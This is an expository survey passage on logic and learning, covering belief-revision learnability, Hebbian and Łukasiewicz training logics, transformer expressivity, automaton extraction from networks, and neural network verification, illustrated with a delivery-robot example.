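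Not every set is learnable. Suppose the post room's weight limit is a whole number of kilograms, or there is no limit, and the learner sees only the weights of accepted parcels. Baltag and colleagues prove that if a learner succeeds in a world, there is a finite sequence of observations after which no further observations true in that world can change its answer. Take such a sequence for the world with no limit, where the learner's final answer is "no limit", and suppose the heaviest parcel in it weighs 40 kg. A post room with a 40 kg limit could have produced the same sequence. Every later parcel accepted there is also consistent with "no limit", so the learner never corrects its answer.

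A set of worlds is learnable only if each world has a finite "tell-tale". This is a set of observations, true in that world, that rules out every other world whose observable truths all hold in that world too. "No limit" has no tell-tale, because any finite list of weights also fits a limit at the heaviest of them. In the new building, "the post room accepts letters" is a tell-tale for "letters only". It doesn't rule out "both", but if "both" is the actual world, a crate will eventually appear and reveal this.

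Baltag and colleagues prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision are *universal*, meaning that for every learnable set of worlds there is an initial ranking with which they succeed. The proof builds the ranking from the tell-tales, placing world $s$ ahead of world $t$ whenever $t$ fits the tell-tale of $s$. (The tell-tales must be chosen carefully so that the ranking has no cycles.) Once the observations include the tell-tale of the actual world, every world that conditioning hasn't deleted fits that tell-tale, so the actual world ranks ahead of all the others. True observations can't delete it, so it stays first. For the new building, this method ranks letters-only and crates-only ahead of the world with both, which is a bias toward the most cautious hypothesis, as in Plotkin's generalisation.

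Minimal revision isn't universal, as the new building shows. Suppose the post room accepts both, and the robot sees letters and crates alternately, starting with a letter. If "both" ranks last, each letter brings letters-only to the front and each crate brings crates-only, so the robot alternates between two false beliefs for ever. Ranking "both" ahead of letters-only doesn't help, because if the post room accepts only letters, every observation also fits "both" and the robot never gives it up. A tie between them never breaks, for the same reason. Conditioning and lexicographic revision succeed because the effect of the first letter is still there when the crate arrives, whereas minimal revision changes so little of the ranking that the crate cancels what the robot learned from the letter.

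For some sets of worlds, the right ranking can't have a most plausible world. Suppose the robot has to learn how many people work in the building from reports of the form "at most 35". If it starts out believing there are 10 and there are really 20, every true report will also be true of 10, so a policy that keeps a belief for as long as the data agree with it will never correct the mistake. To succeed with such a policy, the robot must find every number less plausible than the next one up. It then has no first choice before the first report, and if that report is "at most 35", it chooses 35. Much of the literature on belief revision rules out such rankings, but Baltag and colleagues show that no policy of this conservative kind is universal without them.

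"Universal" is a weaker claim here than the one Putnam refuted, because the ranking depends on the set of worlds, someone has to supply both, and the proof doesn't require the ranking to be computable. *Logic and Learning* contains a result about computation. Its learner receives a stream of basic facts and looks for a first-order formula that defines a concept. A single program, given a list of axioms describing the possible worlds, succeeds whenever any learner could, even one that no computer can run. The axioms are an assumption about the problem that the user provides, like the models that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss.

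### Errors and refusals

All of this assumes that every observation is true. Suppose the post room accepts only letters, and the robot's camera mistakes a large letter for a crate. Conditioning deletes letters-only, which is the actual world. If someone later corrects the mistake with "the post room doesn't accept crates", conditioning also deletes the other two worlds and leaves none. Lexicographic revision moves letters-only to the back of the ranking after the mistake and returns it to the front after the correction. Baltag and colleagues prove that revising by $q$, then by any other observations, then by $\neg q$ gives the same ranking as leaving out the first $q$. Lexicographic revision therefore remains universal if the stream contains finitely many errors and eventually corrects each one, but conditioning does not.

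Corrections like this require negative observations, but Baltag and colleagues argued that minimal revision isn't universal even when the robot can also see refusals. Their example adds a fourth world to the three above, one in which the post room accepts neither letters nor crates. Their argument assumes a ranking without ties, in which the last world never gets to the front because each single observation that is true in it is also true in a world ahead of it. If all four worlds start level, seeing a letter leaves the letters-only world and the world where the post room accepts both in front. Seeing a crate then leaves only the world where it accepts both, which stays in front after any further true observation.

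*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025), which Gierasimczuk also co-wrote, reaches the opposite conclusion from the earlier paper. It finds that minimal revision can learn from positive and negative data whenever the number of worlds is finite. The example with four equally ranked worlds supports this. The paper also proves that minimal revision, starting from a tie, learns every set of worlds in which finitely many observations always single out the actual one. In those cases, minimal revision settles on a world only when the data have eliminated all the others, so the ranking contributes no bias.

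### Learning what already follows

Like agents described at the knowledge level, agents in these models are idealised to know everything their knowledge entails. A theorem is true in every possible world, so the robot can never learn one. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, addresses this kind of learning with a computable method that gives sentences probabilities before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. It sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, if no such strategy can find a pattern in the far-off digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends towards ten cents, long before anyone could compute the digit.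 The method still has an inductive bias, in the weights it gives to different strategies. It is also far too slow for practical use, and its main guarantees concern the long run.

### Neurons that fire together

Few trained systems contain a ranked list of worlds. In *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024) note that it is unclear how earlier dynamic logics of learning relate to the ways neural networks learn. They develop reduction axioms for a network that follows Hebb's rule, which strengthens the link between two neurons when both are active.

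Their networks are finite, and each neuron is either on or off. Every neuron has a link to every neuron in every later layer, and there are no other links. Each link has a rational weight, which may be zero. A neuron turns on when the weights of its links from neurons that are on add up to at least some threshold.

A network with four neurons can show how this works. Three are inputs, for clouds, rain and a roof over the road. They link to a fourth neuron, "wet road", which has a threshold of 1, with weights 0, 1 and −1. Rain alone turns on "wet road", but rain and a roof together don't, because their weights add up to 0.

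Here a formula stands for a set of neurons, whereas in the robot's model it is true in a set of worlds. The logic has two main operators on sets of neurons. $\mathrm{Reach}(S)$ contains every neuron we can reach from $S$ by following links, whatever their weights. $\mathrm{Prop}(S)$ contains every neuron that is on after we switch on $S$ and let the activity spread. For example, $\mathrm{Prop}(\{\text{rain}\})$ contains "wet road", but $\mathrm{Prop}(\{\text{rain}, \text{roof}\})$ doesn't. So the network satisfies the conditional "if it rains, the road is typically wet", and a roof is an exception to it, as a non-monotonic logic allows.

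The learning operator $[\varphi]$ stands for repeated training on $\varphi$. In each repetition, we switch on the neurons for $\varphi$, let the activity spread, and raise the weight of every link between two active neurons by a fixed amount. We continue until further repetitions no longer affect which neurons turn on which others. Suppose we train the small network on clouds and rain together, raising weights by 0.1 each time. A formula from Schultz Kisby and colleagues gives 50 as a sufficient number of repetitions. The weights from clouds and rain rise to 5 and 6, and the weight from the roof stays at −1.

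Clouds alone now turn on "wet road". This is an inductive step, since clouds can occur without rain. Rain and a roof together also turn it on, because 6 − 1 is well above the threshold. The network has lost its exception for roofs, although no roof appeared in training.

We could have predicted both changes without training the network. The main theorem gives the result of switching on $B$ after training on $A$, entirely in terms of the network before training:

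$$\mathrm{Prop}_{\text{after}}(B) = \mathrm{Prop}\big(B \cup (\mathrm{Prop}(A) \cap \mathrm{Reach}(\mathrm{Prop}(A) \cap \mathrm{Prop}(B)))\big)$$

Let $A$ be clouds and rain, and let $B$ be rain and a roof. Before training, $\mathrm{Prop}(A)$ consists of clouds, rain and "wet road", and $\mathrm{Prop}(B)$ consists of rain and the roof. They share only rain. "Wet road" is reachable from rain and is also in $\mathrm{Prop}(A)$, so the formula adds it to $\mathrm{Prop}(B)$, and the exception is gone after training.

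The reduction axioms express this theorem in the logic. For basic facts, "not", "and" and the operator for links, the learning operator moves inward or disappears without changing anything else. Only the operator $T$ ("typically"), which represents the spread of activity, needs a more complicated axiom:

$$[\varphi]T\psi \leftrightarrow T\big([\varphi]\psi \wedge (T\varphi \vee K(T\varphi \vee T[\varphi]\psi))\big)$$

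Here $K$ represents the links. Unlike the axioms for the robot, this axiom does not require $\varphi$ to be true, because one can train a network on any input.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check the proofs of their main theorem and its major lemmas. They believe theirs is the first completeness theorem for any way of training neural networks, but the theorem depends on having complete axioms for the logic without the learning operator. They list some valid axioms for that logic and leave open whether those axioms are complete.

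The theorem also describes only the end of training. After five repetitions in the example, the weights are 0.5, 1.5 and −1. Rain and a roof add up to 0.5, so the exception still holds, and the formula for the end of training would give the wrong answer. An earlier paper, *The Logic of Hebbian Learning* by Kisby, Blanco and Moss, gave valid axioms for a single update but didn't show that they were complete. Schultz Kisby and colleagues say that a complete logic for single updates would be harder to find, although people often want guarantees at every step. The language can express such guarantees, for instance that a classification still holds after training.

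Most networks in use differ from these. Their neurons take a continuous range of values, and few have links from every layer to all later ones. They also learn by gradient descent, usually with backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error. Hebb's rule doesn't compare outputs with correct answers, so there is no error to measure. Schultz Kisby and colleagues call the extension to backpropagation an open question that will need new ideas.

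### Gradient descent, one inference at a time

*Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (Leuştean and Macovei, 2025) does treat gradient descent, but in a different way. Łukasiewicz logic allows every truth value between 0 and 1. "Not $x$" has the value $1 - x$, and "if $x$ then $y$" has the value $1 - x + y$ or 1, whichever is smaller. With rational numbers as multipliers, its formulas define exactly the functions that can be computed by networks that cut off each neuron's value at 0 and 1, so each such network corresponds to a formula.

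Leuştean and Macovei add actions that start, continue and stop training, along with axioms for what each action does. In their example, a network with two inputs should produce an output within 0.1 of 0.8. One axiom passes the inputs through the first layer and then the second. The output is too low, so another axiom replaces the weights with those computed by gradient descent, and the process starts again. A further axiom ends training when the error is small enough. They implemented the system in Lean, although the update function they print changes only the biases (the constants added to each neuron's sum), not the weights.

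Every stage of training is a deduction in this system, just as every run of a Prolog learner is. The logic can also support proofs about the training procedure. For instance, Leuştean and Macovei prove that if an update is under way, the network has not yet reached its final round of training. But they give no reduction axioms, so predicting what the trained network will do requires deriving every update in turn, which takes at least as much work as training it.

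The Hebbian theorem avoids that work because its update ends in a simple state, in which the strengthened links outweigh everything that opposes them. If the rule also lets weights fall, the theorem no longer applies, and someone has to find and prove a new one. Nobody has yet found a comparable shortcut for gradient descent on a network of realistic size, so engineers still have to train such a network and then examine the result to learn what it has learned.

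## Can what a system has learned be written as logical formulas?

Once training ends, a network computes a fixed function, and if it has a fixed number of inputs, some formula describes that function exactly. A computer stores each input in a finite number of bits, so there are only finitely many possible inputs. We can describe each input for which the network answers "yes" and join the descriptions with "or". A network that has learned the conjunction from the parcel example accepts 110 and 111, which gives

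$$(\mathit{sealed} \wedge \mathit{addressed} \wedge \neg\mathit{insured}) \vee (\mathit{sealed} \wedge \mathit{addressed} \wedge \mathit{insured}).$$

This simplifies to $\mathit{sealed} \wedge \mathit{addressed}$.

A counting argument shows that few functions simplify so well. With 20 yes/no inputs there are $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible cases, so there are $2^{1,048,576}$ functions. A formula is a string of symbols drawn from a set of 25: the 20 inputs, "and", "or", "not" and two brackets. There are only about $2^{1,044,868}$ strings of up to 225,000 symbols, so fewer than one function in $2^{3,700}$ has a formula that short. In general, nearly every function of $n$ inputs needs a formula with at least about $2^n / \log_2(n+5)$ symbols.

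Trained networks aren't typical functions, though. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each can compute at most $2^{16,000}$ different functions, a tiny fraction of the total. We can also translate a network's arithmetic exactly into logic, naming each intermediate result so that we don't have to write it out again. Multiplying two 16-bit integers takes over a thousand logical operations, so a network with a million weights becomes a formula with over a billion operations, which is no easier to read than the weights.

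### No two 1s in a row

Suppose the delivery robot logs a 1 for each trip with a heavy crate and a 0 for any other trip. Its motor has to cool after a heavy trip, so a good log never has two 1s in a row. A network learns to accept good logs and reject bad ones. Logs can be any length, so we can no longer list all the inputs, and it isn't obvious that any formula describes what the network does.

We can describe the rule itself in two ways. One is a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. Ours starts in the state *cool*. A 0 leaves it there and a 1 moves it to *warm*. From *warm*, a 0 takes it back to *cool* and a 1 takes it to *overheated*, which it never leaves. It accepts every log that doesn't end in *overheated*. The other description is an LTL formula, which requires that no 1 comes directly after a 1:

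$$\mathbf{G}\,(1 \rightarrow \neg\mathbf{X}\,1)$$

Now suppose that heavy trips come in pairs, out and back, so a complete log has an even number of 1s. The automaton for this rule is simpler still. It has two states, *even* and *odd*, and switches between them at each 1, but no LTL formula expresses the rule.

To see why, consider logs that contain only 1s. A formula can distinguish these logs only by their length, because the rest of the log from any position is also a row of 1s. Each nested "next" lets a formula check one entry further ahead, while "always", "eventually" and "until" don't help to measure length. Induction shows that a formula with at most five nested "next" operators gives the same answer for every row of six or more 1s. Six is even and seven is odd, so the formula is wrong about one of them. The same argument works for any number of "next" operators.

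A network that had learned this rule perfectly would therefore have no LTL description, although its behaviour is very simple. This limitation comes from our choice of logic. If the log also recorded whether the number of heavy trips so far was even, a short LTL formula could express the rule by requiring the last entry to be "even".

### Which logic fits a transformer?

Transformers are the networks behind nearly all large language models. A transformer processes a string of tokens (here 0s and 1s) in layers. In each layer, every position scores other positions and takes in information from those that score highest, which is called attention. Because transformers accept strings of different lengths, researchers ask which sets of strings, called languages, each kind of transformer can recognise.

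Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) proved in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that a simplified kind of transformer recognizes exactly the languages that LTL can define. These transformers use hard attention, in which each position takes information from a single highest-scoring position, and strict masking, which lets a position attend only to positions on one side of it, never to itself. They have no other information about where a token is in the string.

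Two layers of this kind are enough for the motor rule. In the first, each position attends to the previous one and copies its symbol. A position is bad if it holds a 1 and has copied a 1. In the second layer, the last position attends to any bad position, and the transformer rejects the log if there is one.

Translating a transformer into LTL relies on the numbers inside it taking only finitely many values. For each layer and each value, one can use the previous layer's formulas to write a formula that is true at exactly the positions with that value. Attention corresponds to the operator "since", where "$p$ since $q$" is true at a position if $q$ was true at some earlier position and $p$ has been true at every position in between. So "the most recent position with the best score had value $v$" becomes, roughly, "all scores have been lower since a position with value $v$, and no earlier score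 was higher".

Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions. Yang and colleagues give three reasons for studying hard attention anyway. First, trained transformers often concentrate on very few positions. Second, some soft-attention transformers can compute whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even, but in practice training doesn't find them. Hard-attention transformers can't compute this at all, so they are more realistic in that respect. Third, researchers have occasionally used hard attention to make models more efficient or easier to interpret.

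Masking also affects what a transformer can recognise. Standard transformers let a position attend to itself. With this non-strict masking and no further position information, a hard-attention transformer can't distinguish a symbol from an immediate repetition of it. It must treat 010 and 0110 alike, so it can't recognise the motor rule.

In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) studied transformers closer to real models. They used soft attention with fixed precision, meaning that each number has the same number of bits however long the input is. They kept strict masking and left out position information. These transformers match a much smaller part of LTL, in which the only temporal operator is "past" ("this was true at some earlier position"). Equivalently, these transformers recognise a language exactly when its smallest automaton never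 returns to a state it has left.

These transformers cannot express the motor rule, because its automaton goes from *cool* to *warm* and back to *cool*. "Past" can express that there was an earlier 1, but not that the previous entry was a 1. By contrast, the transformers can express "no heavy trips after the alarm", because its automaton never returns to its state before the alarm.

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of languages and tested them on longer strings. The transformers reached 100% accuracy on every language that the theory allows and consistently made errors on the others, whatever the learning rate or random seed. This is good evidence that the theory predicts the outcome of training, at least for simple formal languages.

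Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, argued that fixed precision is too weak a model. Attention weights add up to 1, so if a transformer spreads its attention evenly over a long enough input, each weight rounds to zero. By their estimate, ordinary 16-bit numbers let a transformer attend evenly to about $10^8$ tokens, and 8-bit numbers to only about 2,000. A model that uses 16-bit numbers on inputs of a few thousand tokens never reaches the limit that the fixed-precision theorems depend on. They therefore let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

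They proved that every transformer of this kind has an equivalent sentence in first-order logic with a majority quantifier, which says that a formula holds at half or more of the positions. The proof turns the transformer into circuits and then uses a known translation from such circuits into logic. One can use majority to define exact counting, written $\exists^{k} i$ for "at exactly $k$ positions $i$". That is enough to express an even number of 1s, either because there are none or because their number is $j + j$ for some $j$:

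$$\neg\exists i.\,1(i) \;\vee\; \exists k\,\exists j.\,\big(j + j = k \,\wedge\, \exists^{k} i.\,1(i)\big)$$

The theorem goes in one direction only. Every such transformer has a sentence, but some sentences may have no transformer.

| Idealised transformer | Matching logic | No two 1s in a row | Even number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, strict masking (Yang and colleagues) | LTL, exactly | Recognisable | Not recognisable |
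| Hard attention, non-strict masking (Yang and colleagues) | The part of LTL that ignores immediate repetition, exactly | Not recognisable | Not recognisable |
| Soft attention, fixed precision, strict masking (Li and Cotterell) | LTL with only "past", exactly | Not recognisable | Not recognisable |
| Soft attention, precision growing with input length (Merrill and Sabharwal) | First-order logic with majority, as an upper limit | Expressible in the logic | Expressible in the logic |

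For LTL, an algorithm can always determine whether at least one string satisfies a given formula. *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (2020) proves that no algorithm can do this for first-order logic with majority, even for sentences that use only two variables. Majority quantifiers therefore let us describe more transformers, but no algorithm can always work out what a description implies.

Recent work covers more designs. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) compares types of attention using fragments of LTL, whose operators include "previous". Together, "past" and "previous" can express the motor rule, which requires that no earlier position has a 1 with another 1 just before it. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) uses a quantifier that is true when a formula holds for the majority of pairs of positions.

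These descriptions apply to a transformer that answers in one pass. Most current language models first generate intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, and read them back as further input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, explains how the effect depends on the number of intermediate tokens. If that number grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, first-order logic with majority is still enough to describe what the transformer computes. If it can grow as any polynomial, one idealised kind of transformer recognises exactly the languages that a computer can decide in polynomial time. Least fixed-point logic, which allows recursive definitions, describes the same class. With no limit on the number of tokens, transformers can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can answer every question about what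 they will do.

### Exponentially long formulas

An exact match between transformers and LTL guarantees that an equivalent formula exists but doesn't limit its length. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, showed how to translate any hard-attention transformer into an LTL formula that is at most exponentially longer than the transformer's own description. The best earlier translation was doubly exponential. They also proved that some transformers need formulas that are exponentially longer than their descriptions. Conversely, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger.

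Their hard cases are transformers that check counters. Consider strings made of blocks, each containing an $N$-digit binary number, where the numbers must go up by one from all 0s to all 1s. A fairly small transformer can check this, because it only has to compare each block with the one before. But the shortest acceptable string has $2^N$ blocks, about a million for $N = 20$. Bergsträßer and colleagues arranged blocks in rows and had the transformer also compare each block with the one above it. The resulting transformers have size polynomial in $N$, but their shortest acceptable strings have at least $2^{2^N}$ symbols.

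If an automaton accepts any strings, the shortest one has fewer symbols than the automaton has states. An automaton for one of these languages therefore needs more than $2^{2^N}$ states, which is over $10^{19}$ for $N = 6$. But the shortest string that satisfies an LTL formula can be exponentially longer than the formula, so an LTL formula for one of these languages only has to be exponentially long in $N$.

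This also makes transformers hard to compare. Deciding whether two hard-attention transformers accept the same strings is complete for exponential space, so under standard assumptions any algorithm for it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The worst cases depend on transformers that encode enormous counters, and it is an open question whether training ever produces such transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode these counters and would be easier to check.

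Even without counters, the general translations are too long to write out. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that for every number inside a fixed-precision transformer, in each layer and at each position, there is a formula that is true exactly when that number has a given value. The construction treats each calculation at a single position as a lookup table, which has $2^{160}$ entries for a calculation with ten 16-bit inputs. A useful description therefore has to exploit regularities in what the particular network has learned, and the proof gives no method for finding them.

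### Recovering an automaton from a network

One way to look for a short description of what a network has learned is to query it. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987 learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string is in the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher says whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, gives a string on which it is wrong.

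In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Such a network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. Suppose the network has learned the motor rule. L* first queries the empty log and the logs 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L* constructs a one-state automaton that accepts every log. The equivalence query for this automaton returns the counterexample 11.

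The network accepts 1 but rejects 11, although it accepts both the empty log and the log we get by adding a 1 to it. So the empty log and the log 1 must lead to different states, even though the network accepts both. From now on, L* also asks what happens to each log after one more 1:

| Log so far | Accepted? | Accepted after one more 1? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | *cool* |
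| 0 | yes | yes | *cool* |
| 1 | yes | no | *warm* |
| 10 | yes | yes | *cool* |
| 11 | no | no | *overheated* |
| 110 | no | no | *overheated* |
| 111 | no | no | *overheated* |

Logs with the same pair of answers share a state. The table now gives the next state for each state and symbol, so L* outputs the three-state automaton as its hypothesis after querying only eleven different strings. If the network has learned the rule, this automaton is correct. The method would work just as well for the rule "an even number of 1s", because automata can express it.

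L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far. This is an inductive bias, like the preference for short programs in the rule-learning system Popper. We can know that the proposal is correct only if we have a reliable answer to the equivalence query, which is hard to get for a neural network. A recurrent network whose state is a hundred 32-bit numbers is itself an automaton, with at most $2^{3,200}$ states. If two automata disagree on any string, they disagree on one shorter than their combined number of states, so in principle we could test every string up to that length, but there are far too many to test in practice.

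Weiss and colleagues therefore approximated the answer. They divided the network's possible states into a few regions and treated each region as one state of a rough automaton. Whenever the rough automaton and the one L* proposed classified a string differently, they ran the network on that string. If the proposed automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample, and if the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions. Every counterexample found this way was genuine. But agreement between the two automata didn't prove that either matched the network, and in one experiment the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

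The extraction method usually worked well on small languages. For the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of test languages that includes "no three 0s in a row" and "an even number of 0s and of 1s", it recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each time. From nine networks of different sizes trained on random ten-state automata, it extracted eight automata with 10 or 11 states and one with 155. Their average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. Some extractions took about 11 seconds and others reached the 30-second limit. An earlier method, which split the range of each number in the network's state into two halves, often produced automata with over 60,000 states and didn't finish within 1,000 seconds.

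The failures were at least as informative. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within a few seconds, the extraction found that the network accepted *25.net*, which isn't an email address. Random testing found no such error in 400 seconds. After almost three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

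No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth of nesting, because it would have to count without limit. Finite automata are therefore too weak to describe this rule, just as LTL cannot express that a string has an even number of 1s. Each counterexample led L* to an automaton that handled one more level, until the extraction reached depth eight with a fidelity of 99.98% on the training strings. The extraction also found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

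*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applied the approach to transformers. A Moore machine is an automaton that gives an output in each state. Membership queries are still easy, since they only require running the transformer, but equivalence queries remain intractable in general.

### Fitting temporal formulas to behaviour

If we can only watch a system and can't choose its inputs, we can look for a temporal formula that holds in its good runs and fails in its bad ones. Suppose the robot's good logs include 1000 and 1010, and its bad logs include 0110 and 0011. The formula $\mathbf{G}\,(1 \rightarrow \neg\mathbf{X}\,1)$ fits all four logs, but so does "1", which is true whenever the first trip was heavy. A search for the smallest formula returns "1". Adding 0100 to the good logs and 1100 to the bad ones rules out "1".

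In *Learning Branching-Time Properties in CTL and ATL via Constraint Solving*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) automated this kind of search for formulas in logics that can describe choices. LTL describes single runs, whereas computation tree logic (CTL) also has the quantifiers "on every path" and "on some path", so it can express "wherever the robot goes, it can still get back to the charger", which LTL can't. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds statements about what a group of agents can bring about together.

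The examples here are whole models of systems, showing which states can follow which, and each is labelled good or bad. For each size $n$, starting from 1, Bordais and colleagues construct a propositional formula that encodes a candidate temporal formula and its truth value on each example, and requires these values to match the labels. A SAT solver can satisfy it exactly when some temporal formula of size at most $n$ fits the examples, so the first success gives a smallest formula that fits.

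They prefer small formulas because these are easier to interpret and, in their view, won't overfit the sample. But a formula of size 1 can fit a small sample by coincidence, as with the logs above, so small formulas may still overfit. Searching for the smallest formula also requires negative examples. If all we have is a record of a robot that has never overheated, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which rules nothing out. Some methods generate their own negative examples, but what they learn then depends on which examples they generate.

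### From the copy to the system

Suppose someone has extracted an automaton or a formula from a robot's policy and proved that this copy never leads the robot into the stairwell. If the copy is exactly equivalent to the policy, the policy never leads the robot there either, because the two produce the same runs. For a safety property like this one, it is enough that every run of the policy is also a run of the copy, even if the copy allows other runs. But showing even this requires a proof about the policy itself.

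A copy fitted to observed runs is the product of an inductive step, so a proof about the copy alone implies nothing about the policy. To learn something from it, we need a bound on how often the two differ. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that they choose different actions at some point in a run. In all other runs they take the same actions and, given the same events around them, pass through the same states. So for any requirement $\varphi$,

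$$P(\text{policy violates } \varphi) \le P(\text{copy violates } \varphi) + \varepsilon.$$

If we have proved that the copy never violates $\varphi$, the policy violates it with probability at most $\varepsilon$. We can estimate an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ by testing. If the policy and the copy agree throughout 1,000 independently sampled runs, we can be 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ is below 0.3%. For a robot that makes 200 runs a day, a bound of 0.3% still allows about four falls a week.

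Here $\varepsilon$ applies to whole runs, while published fidelity figures often apply to single decisions. A copy that agrees with the policy on 99.9% of decisions differs from it about once per 1,000-step run, so $\varepsilon$ could be close to 1 and the inequality would provide almost no information.

The bound also holds only for runs from the same source as the test runs. The email network made no errors on its 2,000 test strings, so its error rate on strings of that kind was probably very low. That low rate does not protect against someone who deliberately enters *25.net*.

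### Replacing a policy with a decision tree

One way to avoid the gap between copy and system is to use the copy and discard the network. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues did this with VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network's policy. A decision tree is easy to turn into logic because each path through it is a conjunction of conditions, such as "the door ahead is open and the battery is below 20%", followed by an action.

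A tree trained only on the network's own runs may make a small mistake that takes the robot somewhere the network never went, where the tree has no examples to follow. VIPER therefore lets the tree take control, records the situations that arise, and adds them to the training data along with the actions the network would have taken. It then fits a new tree and repeats.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action has serious consequences. Whether the robot keeps left or right in an open corridor hardly matters, but one wrong action at the stairwell door can make it fall. A tree could agree with the network on 99% of decisions and still be wrong at that door every time, so fidelity alone is a poor measure of safety.

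Bastani and colleagues obtained a tree that provably never loses a simple game based on Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Each tree performed as well as the network it had learned from. These proofs need no bound on $\varepsilon$, because they are about the tree itself, which is the policy in control. However, the tasks were small, and a few numbers, such as positions and speeds, described each situation. A robot that works from camera images would need either a tree that tests individual pixels or another network to turn the images into conditions like "the door ahead is open". With another network, a proof about the tree would hold only to the extent that the network's output was correct.

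## Can a trained network be proved to meet a specification?

A robot that steers by camera can hardly do without its network, so a proof about its behaviour has to deal with the network itself. Once training stops, the network multiplies, adds and applies a few simple functions in a fixed order, and we can reason about these operations however the weights were found. Good training makes it more likely that the network meets its specification, but it isn't a premise of the proof. (If the network later resumes learning, the proof no longer applies to it.)

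### Two sensors and two neurons

The standard verification problem consists of a network $N$, a region $X$ of possible inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is

$$N(x) \in Y \ \text{ for every } x \in X.$$

In image classification, $X$ might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness level in each pixel, and $Y$ might contain the outputs that mean "stop sign". A counterexample is an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$.

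Suppose the delivery robot has two sensors with readings $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, and a small network computes

$$N(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a).$$

Many networks apply the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at each neuron, which is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. We want to prove that the output is at most 1. This is true because the network computes how far apart the readings are, but a verifier has to prove it from the weights alone.

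The fastest method computes a range for each neuron in turn. Since $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, $a - b$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak. The sum can't reach 2, because $a - b$ and $b - a$ can't both equal 1, but the method ignores how the neurons are related. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) attributes the "stupid mistakes" of such methods to severe overestimates, although it adds that the methods work well in practice.

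We split the region into two cases. If $a \ge b$, then $b - a$ is at most 0, so the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If $a < b$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so we have proved the claim.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole region. If they are too weak, it picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, treats the two possibilities as separate cases, and computes new bounds for each. It keeps splitting any case where the bounds still don't prove the claim. When every neuron in a case is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function there, and linear programming (a standard method for optimising linear functions under linear constraints) finds its exact maximum. With exact arithmetic and enough time, the procedure always ends in a proof or a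 counterexample.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never exceeds the straight line $(x + 1)/2$. If we replace both neurons by this line, the sum is at most

$$\frac{(a - b) + 1}{2} + \frac{(b - a) + 1}{2} = 1,$$

which proves the claim without any splitting, because $a$ and $b$ cancel. This is linear bound propagation. It still overestimates, since it gives 1 even when $a = b$ and the true output is 0. In a deeper network, later layers would build on such overestimates, so verifiers usually need both linear bounds and splitting.

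### Why there is no fast method for every network

A network with $n$ ReLU neurons can have up to $2^n$ cases, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. Good bounds eliminate most of them in practice, but probably no method can do so for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly.

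We can see why by turning logical formulas into networks. In the problem 3-SAT, one has to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each clause a neuron. For this clause, the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - p - q)$, which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The inputs might also take values such as 0.5, so we add two neurons for each variable that compute

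$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2p - 1).$$

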